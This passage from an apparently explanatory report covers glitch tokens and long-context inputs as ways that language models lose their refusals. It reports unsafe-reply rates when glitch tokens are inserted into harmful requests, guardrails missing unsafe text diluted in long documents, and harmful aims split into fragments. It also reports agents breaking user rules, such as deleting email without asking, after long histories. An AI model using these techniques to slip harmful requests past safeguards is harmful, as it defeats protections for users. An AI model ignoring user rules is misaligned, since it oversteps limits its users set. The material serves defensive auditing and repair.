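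The broader tests also seem to catch many ordinary tokens. Under the three-task definition, Li, Liu and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three popular collections of instructions and conversations. A model could hardly hold a conversation if each of those tokens put it into a degenerate state. The two Llama 2 chat models they tested, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, have the same vocabulary and training data, so tokens missing from that data should have caused trouble in both. But only about a third of the two models' glitch tokens overlapped.

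Some of the failures have ordinary explanations. Asked to repeat the fragment "romatic", GPT-3.5 wrote "romantic", which looks like a spelling correction. Li, Liu and colleagues list GPT-4's refusal to repeat an insult as a glitch symptom. Exact scoring also counts a missing leading space as a failure, though Land and Bartolo saw models drop that space even from normal tokens.

### Is a miscounted letter a sign of a degenerate state?

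The letter-counting task is the most doubtful part of the broad definition. A model receives a word as a vocabulary number rather than as letters, so it has to learn the spelling from other text. It may use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

*GlitchPatch* defends the task by pointing out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, which suggests that the failures come from particular tokens rather than a general inability to count. But long and rare words are also harder to count for ordinary reasons, so a token can fail the task without causing abnormal activations.

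The paper's counts suggest a way to separate the two explanations, because it tested two pairs of models with a shared vocabulary. A larger model should do better if the task depends mainly on ability, but both models should have trouble with an entry that neither learned.

| Result | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Gemma 4, E4B to 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 to 10,049 (−14%) | 23,464 to 21,740 (−7%) |
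| Repeats correctly, fails spelling | 4,846 to 3,439 (−29%) | 11,688 to 7,820 (−33%) |
| Fails only counting | 5,447 to 2,390 (−56%) | 13,135 to 6,485 (−51%) |

In both pairs, the larger model had roughly half as many failures that involved only counting, but a similar number of repetition failures. This fits the view that counting errors are mostly an ordinary weakness. Two pairs are too few to prove it, and nobody has recorded activations separately for tokens that fail only the counting task.

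The same correction lowers the figure for Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model. *GlitchPatch* labels 29,451 of its 248,320 vocabulary entries (11.86%) as glitch tokens. Excluding those that fail only at counting leaves 23,706 (9.5%), and 16,884 (6.8%) fail at repetition. The tests ran with the model's reasoning switched off, so it could not write out the letters before counting them.

An audit should therefore report results for repetition, spelling and counting separately. If a model fails to repeat a token across several prompts, that is good evidence of a glitch token. A spelling error alone is weaker evidence, and a counting error alone is best classified as a character-level mistake unless the activations are also abnormal.

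### One token through an audit

Here is the username from the merge example again, this time in an imaginary model with 100,000 vocabulary entries. All the numbers are invented.

1. The auditor decodes entry 87,412 and gets "xqz". The tokenizer turns "xqz" back into entry 87,412, so a user can produce it by typing. With a space in front, the string becomes two other entries, so the test prompts must not add one.
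2. The entry's input row has a norm of 0.04, while the median is 1.1. It ranks 310th from the bottom, well within the 2,000 entries that make up the lowest 2%.
3. On the three repetition prompts, the entry's highest probabilities are 0.2%, 0.6% and 0.03%. All are below 1%, so the entry is a confirmed glitch token by Land and Bartolo's rule. A normal entry of the same length reaches 98%.
4. The auditor then enters the same text as three separate tokens, "x", "q" and "z", and the model repeats it correctly. The fault therefore lies in the vocabulary entry and has nothing to do with the odd string.
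5. At a middle layer, the token's hidden state has a norm of 310. Ordinary tokens at that distance from the start stay between 20 and 80. Together with the failed repetition, this justifies calling the state degenerate.
6. Finally, the auditor sends the string through the full service 20 times, using the normal chat template. It comes back wrong 19 times, so ordinary users can run into the fault.

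If the norm in step 5 had been in the usual range, the entry would still be a glitch token, but the audit would not have shown a degenerate state. The report should give the model version, the settings, the entry number and the exact string.

"Mediabestanden", the Dutch word for media files, is a glitch token in Llama 2. Land and Bartolo confirmed this with their repetition prompts, and Wu and colleagues report that the chat model answered "hello world" when they asked it to repeat the word.

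### What an outsider can test

Someone with only API access can still test whether a model can repeat a token, if they can guess which strings are single tokens. Some developers publish their tokenizers, and related models often share one. If a vocabulary is public, Land and Bartolo suggest looking for long entries contained in even longer ones, since these are likely to be leftover fragments.

One way to test a model through its API is to ask it to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code without changing any of them, since a copying task leaves little room for legitimate variation. In these tests, Mistral's medium model failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fits the view that it was derived from a Llama model. Claude 2.1 failed on some fragments from the Claude 2 vocabulary, but none of them caused failures in Claude 3, which seems to have a different tokenizer.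 OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings tested.

Simple prompts can also reveal glitch tokens. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes an exploration in which DeepSeek's models were told to repeat a string and nothing else. They mistook one token, a misspelling of "name" with a leading space, for an emoji in some cases and a mathematical expression in others.

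garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, has a ready-made probe with 100 suspected glitch tokens and a slower one with the full list. The short probe is off by default, so a clean garak report may not cover glitch tokens at all. Even when it runs, a pass means little if the model has a different tokenizer, which will split the listed strings into ordinary pieces.

Inserting a space or hyphen into the suspect string is a useful control because it makes the tokenizer use different vocabulary entries. If the model can copy the altered string but not the original, a faulty entry is the likely cause. However, an API test can't show that the model's internal state is degenerate. The API may also behave differently from the chat website, as OpenAI's playground did in 2023.

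### Reports about GPT-5 and later models

*GlitchPatch* states that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cites one report for each. The GPT-5 report concerns vocabulary entries, but the other two don't identify a faulty token. The GPT-6 source is a bug report about an endless repetition loop, and the Claude source, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is about the model continuing unfinished messages.

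The GPT-5 evidence comes from *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025). OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 entries and extends GPT-4o's tokenizer. Finke says GPT-5 also uses GPT-4o's tokenizer. An outsider can therefore search gpt-oss's embeddings for strings to try on GPT-5.

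When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat an Abkhaz word meaning "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". Finke then chose Chinese vocabulary entries with large embedding norms, many of them spam phrases for gambling and adult websites, and asked GPT-5 to translate each one and name its language. Of the 49 entries in the published table, GPT-5 got 18 right in all four attempts and 19 wrong in all four. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were translatable and GPT-5's errors probably came from its vocabulary.

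This is good evidence of glitch tokens in the August 2025 version of GPT-5, although it rests on only four attempts per entry, and a wrong translation is a less strict test than failed repetition. Finke also infers from the correct answers that GPT-5 had seen those phrases in training, which is plausible but harder to prove.

These suspect entries had unusually large norms, so a search for small norms, which works well in many other models, would have missed them. Finke could not explain the large values, and a commenter on the post warned that the norm depends on many factors besides how often a token appeared. An auditor of a new model should therefore check both ends of the range, along with a random sample from the middle. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 need their own tests, since the tokenizer or training data can change between versions.

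## Measuring and repairing the harm glitch tokens do

A token that a model can't repeat may still do little harm. To judge the risk, a tester needs to know how often glitch tokens spoil an answer and how often they lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Two studies from 2026 measured unsafe replies to requests containing glitch tokens, and their results differ by a factor of four.

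### Wrong answers

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested each token in three tasks. The model had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence that included it, and complete code that used it as a name. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. One model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts.

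Glitch tokens did much less damage in ordinary benchmark questions. Across ten models and four benchmarks, the team found 489 cases where a question contained a glitch token that their repair would replace. Replacing it turned five wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones, and did not change the other 482 outcomes. So a glitch token matters mainly when the answer depends on that exact string, as it often does with product names, database fields and variable names.

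### Two very different unsafe rates

The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply. A garbled reply may be neither unsafe nor a refusal, so the unsafe rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, which Tang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36% across the models they tested. Their repair, GlitchEdit, cut the rate to 2.87%. They told nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about the problem.

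*GlitchPatch* followed in October. It shares several authors with the August study and describes its protocol as the same. For each of three models, the team put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests, one token per request. The average unsafe rate was 23.4%, and the new repair cut it to 6.1%. The paper describes the 23.4% rate as reproducing earlier findings, but only the direction of the effect is the same.

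Token selection could explain much of the gap. The October study drew tokens at random from a broad list. For each model, 15% to 29% of the tokens on that list had failed only the letter-counting test, which is weak evidence of a fault. If the August study used tokens already known to be effective, its figure is closer to a worst case.

Retries could have a similar effect. If every attempt had an independent 23.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 12 different tokens would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. At the repaired rate of 6.1%, at least one of 12 attempts would still succeed about 53% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent and a model may refuse some requests whatever token they contain.

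Prompt design may matter too. The August abstract mentions "straightforward exploitation methods", which suggests that the prompts did more than include a glitch token. The October test also limited replies to 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so a reply that turned harmful after that point would have counted as safe.

The choice of models seems less likely to explain the whole gap. The October rates for the three models ranged from 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B to 30.9% for Mistral 7B, all far below 96%.

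Judging is another possible cause. In October, GPT-5.6 Terra judged the replies and agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled outputs. A 7% disagreement matters little for a rate of 23.4%, but it is larger than the 6.1% rate after repair, so the true rate there could be close to zero or about twice as high as reported.

### The missing control

Neither result shows how much the glitch tokens added to the unsafe rate. The August abstract gives no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, and the October paper reports no run with an ordinary word in place of the token, or with nothing added. Some chat models comply with a fair share of harmful requests even without such tokens. If Mistral 7B had given unsafe replies to 20% of the plain requests, the tokens would have added about 11 percentage points, compared with about 29 if it had done so for only 2%.

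The October experiment has a partial control. GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell exactly the same text, so the requests in the repaired run had the same wording as before. The fall from 23.4% to 6.1% must therefore come from the change of tokens. This is good evidence that the vocabulary entries themselves affect safety in these three models. But the team did not record activations during these requests, so the result doesn't show that the unsafe replies came from degenerate internal states.

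The August study also reports that glitch tokens transfer across model families, tokenizers, commercial systems and moderation systems. Transfer between tokenizers is surprising, because a faulty embedding row in one model can't explain a failure in another model that never uses that row. Perhaps the vocabularies overlap, or the strings are strange enough to cause failures however they are tokenized, or the surrounding prompt causes most of the failures. Running the same prompts with ordinary tokens would help to separate these explanations.

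The result on moderation systems is more urgent for defenders. Many services rely on a separate classifier to catch unsafe requests and replies, and that classifier is often a language model with its own vocabulary. It needs its own glitch-token test before defenders count it as a second layer of protection.

A test that separates the possible causes needs four versions of each harmful request. The rates here are invented:

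| Version of the request | Unsafe rate | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 5% | |
| An ordinary word added | 6% | 1 point, from adding anything at all |
| The glitch string added, spelled with ordinary tokens | 9% | 3 points, from the odd string |
| The glitch string added as its single faulty token | 23% | 14 points, from the vocabulary entry |

Without the first three rows, a tester would see only the 23% and might attribute all of it to the glitch token. The ordinary word should roughly match the glitch string in length, language and position. The tester should record garbled replies separately, since a model that can no longer process the request may look safe.

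### Three repairs inside the model

**Correcting activations.** GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues built to find glitch tokens, can also repair them. It first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model and finds two groups of feed-forward neurons in the later layers: those whose activations exceed a set level for more than 99% of the sample, and those whose activations never do. When a glitch token appears, it adds a fixed amount to each activation in the first group and divides each activation in the second by a fixed factor. In Llama 2 7B it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

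Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate of 50.06% across five models. The method noticeably reduced general ability, with Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge benchmark falling from 45.3% to 41.7%. It also needs access to the model's activations while the model is serving users, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

**Editing embeddings.** GlitchEdit changes the glitch token's row in the embedding matrix. *GlitchPatch* describes the version used in its comparison, which mixes that row with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours. This version tries different proportions in steps of a tenth and keeps the original row if no mixture makes the model behave correctly.

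As an invented example, suppose an untrained row is (0.02, 0.01) and its normal neighbours average (0.80, 0.40). Mixing the two equally gives (0.41, 0.205), which is much more like the inputs the layers have learned to process. The method needs no training and adds no delay once the edit is in place. But in models that use one matrix for both input and output, the edit also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

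**A gated adapter.** Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trainable correction to two matrices in each of the later feed-forward steps:

$$W'=W+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ sets how narrow they are, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. Both $r$ and $\alpha$ are 4, and the correction adds about 1.2 million parameters to Llama 2 7B, far less than 0.1% of the model. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 if it doesn't, so other prompts go through the original model.

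However, the gate opens for the whole prompt, so the correction also affects ordinary tokens. Gemma 2B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 10.99% to 9.33%, while its MMLU score rose from 38.14% to 40.27%. If the gate works as described, these changes came from questions that contained tokens on the glitch list. A user can also open the gate deliberately by including one of these tokens. Every training example for the adapter shows the model repeating a string on request, so a provider has good reason to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests when the gate is open.

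### Why the repair rates fell in a later comparison

Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average across five older models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tested it on ten mostly newer models, and the average was 70.73%. GlitchProber's rate fell further, from about 50% to 24.63%.

On Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested, Fan and colleagues measured 95.09% for GlitchCleaner and the later comparison found 68.07%, so newer models are not the main reason for its lower figure. The stricter definition of a repair doesn't explain it either. *GlitchPatch* requires a token to pass repetition, spelling and counting, but GlitchCleaner still averaged just 68.3% when *GlitchPatch* scored only the tokens that had failed repetition.

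A more likely explanation is that Fan and colleagues tested the adapter on the same tokens and type of prompt they had used to train it. Their figure therefore shows how well the adapter learned its training examples. The later figure is a better guide to what happens when a user words a request differently.

*GlitchPatch* compares all four repairs on the same tests. Build times are for eight A100 processors. The count of broken tokens is a total out of about 1.58 million normal tokens, and all other figures are averages over ten models.

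| Repair | What it changes | Fix rate | Normal tokens broken | Build time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations, during each request | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a trained adapter | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | Under 0.1% |

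GlitchPatch's developers ran this comparison, and some of them had also worked on GlitchEdit. They had to adapt the older methods to new models, and the results can depend heavily on the implementation. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of GlitchProber cut Llama 2's speed from 66.30 tokens per second to 11.82, an 82% slowdown compared with the 9.2% in the table. Their own adapter reduced it to 62.83. An independent team should repeat the comparison before a provider relies on small differences.

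A higher fix rate does not guarantee a lower unsafe rate:

| Repair | Unsafe rate, Mistral 7B | Unsafe rate, Qwen3.8-27B | Unsafe rate, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% |
| GlitchProber | 28.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| GlitchPatch | 9.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |

GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented many more unsafe replies. Perhaps a mixture of normal rows gives the model a vector that it can process but that doesn't contain the token's spelling. This would help the model recognize and refuse harmful requests, but not copy the token accurately. Nobody has tested this explanation by recording activations before and after the edit.

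*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found that toxicity scores often fall after a model edit because the model has started to produce degenerate text. This could also have lowered the unsafe rates above, which don't distinguish a clear refusal from nonsense. The same applies to GlitchEdit's 2.87% in the August study, although that study's abstract reports that the models kept their overall performance.

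### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the tokenizer's rule for creating each glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones, and the total number of faulty tokens went up. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", for example, so deleting the rule for "rastructure" splits a normal word into three pieces that the model handles badly.

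GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and changes its output. Before deployment, it looks for the best replacement for each known glitch token.

**Candidate paths.** The software lists the ways to spell the token's text with normal vocabulary entries. If "qz" is a normal entry, the invented glitch token "xqz" has two possible paths, "x" + "q" + "z" and "x" + "qz". The path "xq" + "z" is not allowed, because "xq" is also a glitch token. Many real tokens have dozens of paths, so the software estimates how often each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces fails, and keeps the eight most promising paths.

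**Utility.** Each of these paths must pass three check prompts, one each for repetition, spelling and counting. The software then runs 12 further prompts and calculates

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

where $m_+$ is the number of prompts that the model passed with the original token. $N_{\text{fix}}$ counts the failed prompts that it now passes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ counts the passed prompts that it now fails, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens.

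Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with "xqz" as a single token. The three-piece path fixes 7 of the 8 failures, breaks nothing and adds two tokens, so its utility is $7/12-0-0.005\approx0.58$. The two-piece path fixes all 8 failures but breaks one prompt that used to work, so its utility is $8/12-2/4-0.0025\approx0.16$. The model passes 11 prompts with either path, but the three-piece path scores much higher because it breaks nothing. A path also needs a utility above 0.05, which rules out changes that bring only a tiny gain.

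**Independent confirmation.** The winning path must then pass four prompts that weren't used to select it. If it fails any of them, the software keeps the original token. It doesn't try the next-best path, because testing one candidate after another would turn the confirmation prompts into a second round of selection.

Each confirmed replacement becomes one entry in a lookup table. In the example, the entry maps the number for "xqz" to the three numbers for "x", "q" and "z". When a user sends a prompt, the tokenizer works as usual, and the software then replaces any token number it finds in the table. The text, the tokenizer and the weights stay the same.

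The search makes a large difference. In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch fixed 87.50% of glitch tokens. Using only the top-ranked path for each token fixed 71.83%, and splitting every token into single bytes fixed only 51.29%, even with no limit on length. Across all ten models, GlitchPatch's fix rate ranged from 80.50% to 91.04%. The mean was 82.24% for tokens that had failed repetition, the clearest sign of a fault.

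The table contains only glitch tokens, so no normal token got worse. A replacement could still affect the words around it, so the team asked questions about neighbouring words in 500 sentences for each of three models. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### What the lookup table cannot repair

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5.00%) have no alternative path because they are short basic units or single bytes that the tokenizer can't split further. Another 7.50% have at least one path but remain faulty, mostly because no replacement met the usefulness threshold. In total, 3,681 glitch tokens remain unrepaired.

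Tokens that the audit missed also pass through unchanged. The table changes only the input, so it can't help a model that fails to write a particular token in its answer.

A table is valid only for the exact model it was built for. Fine-tuning can change how well the model handles each piece, so the developer has to rebuild the table after any change to the weights or the tokenizer. Rebuilding took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours for the models in the study. An old table would still preserve the text, but its replacements might no longer be the best or might do harm.

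Replacing tokens can also create a safety problem. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) found that splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way can get it past safety classifiers. The fall in unsafe replies suggests that GlitchPatch usually makes a model safer, but its selection prompts test only repetition, spelling and counting. A provider should therefore add harmful requests to those prompts before accepting a table.

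### Choosing a repair

A provider who can change the model has more options. For a model already in use, GlitchPatch has the best results and is the easiest to undo. GlitchEdit could also cover some of the tokens that have no alternative path. The provider would have to edit the embeddings before building the table, since the edit changes the weights. Tang and colleagues tested the two methods only separately, so the combination needs its own tests of refusals and general ability.

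A provider can also address the cause of glitch tokens in its next model, by training the tokenizer on the same text as the model or by making sure every vocabulary entry appears often enough in training. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute such declines to broader training data, though they did not test this directly.

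A provider that has to keep the weights fixed, perhaps because each change would require new approval, can still use GlitchPatch if it controls the step between the tokenizer and the model. A company that rents a model through a text-only interface doesn't control that step, because the host tokenizes the text. It can keep known glitch strings out of its own templates and data, or break them up with a space or hyphen where the exact spelling doesn't matter, and report the fault to the model's developer.

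Blocking the remaining glitch tokens is risky when the model's weights can't be changed. Some of them are single bytes that the tokenizer needs for rare characters, so a strict block could reject a person's name or a whole message in a less common script. It makes more sense to let these tokens through and check the model's replies to them more closely.

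## Testing refusals in very long contexts

Very long inputs need their own tests, because fixes for repetition and glitch tokens don't cover them. These tests mainly need to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests at the lengths agents reach in normal work. Counting refusals isn't enough to determine this, because a model that has lost track of its task may neither refuse nor do anything harmful.

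### What changes as the input grows

Long inputs put tokens at distances from each other that were rare in training. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the failures they saw, but they did not test it, so it is still a conjecture about why models stop refusing.

Attention also spreads over more tokens, but the dilution formula doesn't show how much this affects safety. The clearest measurements come from guardrails, separate classifiers that label requests and replies as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting different settings of the same model separately, on unsafe passages placed in harmless Wikipedia text. On average, the guardrails caught 76.0% of the unsafe passages in texts of 256 words but only 25.1% in texts of 32,768 words.

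To separate dilution from length, the team also filled texts of the same sizes with copies of the unsafe passage. The catch rate fell much less, from 85.4% to 67.5%, so dilution probably explains most of the loss in the main test. Length alone may not explain the rest, because this control is extremely repetitive and repetition can itself cause failures.

In six of the guardrails, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five. Deleting everything except that passage raised the average catch rate from 47.8% to 70.2%. Boosting attention to the passage in a few selected heads raised the catch rate by up to 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same in random heads did not help. This is good causal evidence that attention dilution weakens guardrails, though these heads account for only part of the drop in catch rate.

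The evidence for chat models is weaker. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that the share of attention on the initial input falls as a model's reasoning gets longer, and attributed unsafe answers to this decline. But that share would fall in almost any model as the text grows, so the measurement alone can't show that the decline caused the unsafe answers.

A long history can also put a rule far from the action it should govern. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 103 scenarios in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In one, a user tells an agent to clean up an inbox but to ask before deleting any email. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to continue. Each scenario had four versions, with a short or long history and with or without a reminder of the rule in the latest request. The table shows how often five of the seven models completed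 the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, reminder | Short, no reminder | Long, reminder | Long, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For most of these models, a long history did little harm when the rule was close to the request. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, but it completed only 13% of the long tasks safely even with a reminder, which looks more like a general breakdown.

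Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard that stores each rule, adds the relevant ones to later requests and checks every action before it runs. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in five repetitions of each of the 103 scenarios. Because there were so few scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The rules in these tests came from the user, whereas a refusal learned in safety training comes from the weights and has no position in the text. Distance within the text is therefore a better explanation for a forgotten instruction than for a model that stops refusing.

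### Agent tasks with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues tested refusals directly with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. Its public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories of harm, and each task has four versions. The team used the easiest version, which gives detailed steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures would reflect the context more than task difficulty. A rubric scored how much of the task the agent completed, and a language model judged whether it had refused. The team also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

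They padded the tasks with four kinds of text:

- Random tokens from a model vocabulary
- Unrelated fiction in five genres
- Wikipedia articles and textbooks on subjects related to the task
- Descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore

The padding went either before the task description, like the history of earlier work, or after it, like material that a user adds later. It ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano also had a test with 800,000. Each setting had at least three runs. These are the results for random tokens placed after the task:

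| Model | Stated input limit | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
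| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

The paper gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast's reduced refusal rate. The abstract puts it at about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the original 80%, or about 40%. Refusals fell either way, but the size of the drop is uncertain, so quoting the 10% alone would be a mistake. The DeepSeek result is also puzzling. The paper compares runs with no padding to runs with 200,000 tokens of padding, but gives the model's context limit as 128,000 tokens.

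GPT-5's result is encouraging but narrow. The longest input filled less than half of the model's stated context limit, and nobody measured whether the model could still do harmless tasks at that length.

With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano was even less capable than with 200,000, but it refused less often. Refusals therefore rose and then fell as the input grew, so testing only the shortest and longest inputs would have missed the peak.

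**The choice of filler.** GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the filler was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Some of those other tasks were harmful themselves, so they may have triggered refusals. The random tokens came from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 entries, which may include glitch tokens. If 1% of the entries were faulty, 200,000 random tokens would contain about 2,000 faulty ones, and a failure might have little to do with length. In older open models, however, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that context length mattered more than the harmfulness of the filler.

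In both models for which the paper compares padding positions, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. The team attributes the difference to the gap this padding puts between the instructions and the point where the agent starts work. This explanation fits the later results on forgotten rules.

A small share of agents refused only after they had called at least one tool. Longer padding increased the proportion of these late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A real agent might already have collected private data or sent a message before refusing, so a late refusal should not count as a full success.

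Comparisons between models need some caution. GPT-4.1-nano judged refusals for three of the models, including itself, while GPT-4o judged GPT-5's with a modified prompt. The team accessed the models through commercial services, which may have applied their own safety filters. The padding also contained no code or tool logs, which make up much of a real agent's history.

### Reading a changed refusal rate

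A refusal rate means little unless we also know how often the model completes the harmful task competently and how often it fails or produces incoherent output. The invented example below uses 100 harmful requests and a set of matched harmless tasks. All three models start with the results in the first row.

| Case | Refused | Completed competently | Failed or incoherent | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused |
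|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short input | 80 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 2% |
| Long input, model A | 40 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 2% |
| Long input, model B | 40 | 3 | 57 | 5% | 2% |
| Long input, model C | 85 | 1 | 14 | 10% | 80% |

Models A and B have the same refusal rate with long inputs, but Model A is much more dangerous. It is as capable as it was with short inputs, completing 90% of the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse, and it completes three times as many of them (54 of 60, compared with 18 of 20). Model B completes only 5% of the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse.

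Model B may be unable to carry out a harmful request that it would otherwise comply with, or it may have failed to interpret the request at all. The test can't distinguish these, so the tester should report that the model's refusals are unproven at this context length, not that the model is safe. The model might still be able to complete a simpler harmful task, and the next version may handle long inputs better without having better safeguards.

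Model C refuses 80% of the harmless tasks, so it has mostly stopped distinguishing them from harmful ones. Counting only refusals would make it look safer.

Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens resembles model B. It scored zero on harmless tasks, so even a refusal rate of 10% would not mean that it carried out the other 90% of harmful tasks.

GPT-4.1-nano's results can be separated into two effects. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. The share of tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, which would by itself reduce the score to about 63% of its original value. The rest of the drop requires the quality of the remaining attempts to fall to about

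$$\frac{1/3}{0.60/0.95}\approx 0.53$$

of its former level. That is close to the drop on harmless tasks, where the score halved. So the model refused more often and was also about half as capable when it tried. The calculation is rough, since the published figures are rounded and refused tasks can earn partial credit.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, so these refusals don't necessarily mean that safety training worked better in long contexts. For example, a confused model might apologize that it can't help, and a judge could easily count that as a refusal. Measuring the refusal rate on harmless tasks would help show how often this happens.

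### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

In AgentHarm, the prompt states the harmful task openly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied a harder case, in which the harmful aim is scattered through a text and the final question sounds neutral. They wrote each of 100 harmful requests in four ways. One stated the request in a single place, and the other three split it into two to four fragments that the model had to combine. They tested 15 models with the fragments alone and then with the fragments spread through books, at total lengths of about 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

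The figures below are the average share of answers that did not fully carry out the harmful request.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one place | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Inferred from fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Splitting the request caused most of the failure, lowering the share of safe responses by 45 percentage points before the team added any text. The longer context lowered it by another 13 points, and nearly all of that drop had occurred by 16,000 tokens. A tester who ran only the 64,000-token version might attribute the whole 58-point drop to the long context.

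The effect of context length varies so much between models that neither the average nor one model's result is a good guide to another model. For openly stated requests, more than half of the decline at 64,000 tokens came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. The other 14 models still averaged about 97%. For requests in the most complex form, GPT-oss-20b fell from 86% to 40%, but Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking rose from 29% to 64%.

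The models could usually work out what the fragments meant. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests in the same fragmented forms, it reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. So the model could do the reasoning but often failed to refuse when the reconstructed request was harmful.

The same control raises a doubt about the results for requests stated in one place. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b handled only 75% of the harmless requests correctly, yet 99% of its answers to the harmful ones counted as safe. An answer counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so, as with model B, some of the safe answers may have come from a model that never found the request.

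At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses to fragmented requests rose with reasoning effort, from 12% at low to 40% at medium and 63% at high. In an analysis of GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens, failures to recognize the harmful aim fell from 72.7% of answers at low effort to 13.0% at high effort. These results complicate the claim that long reasoning weakens safeguards by diluting attention. Extra reasoning may draw attention away from the input but also help the model identify the request's purpose, and in these tests the benefit was larger. Any long-context result should therefore include the reasoning setting.

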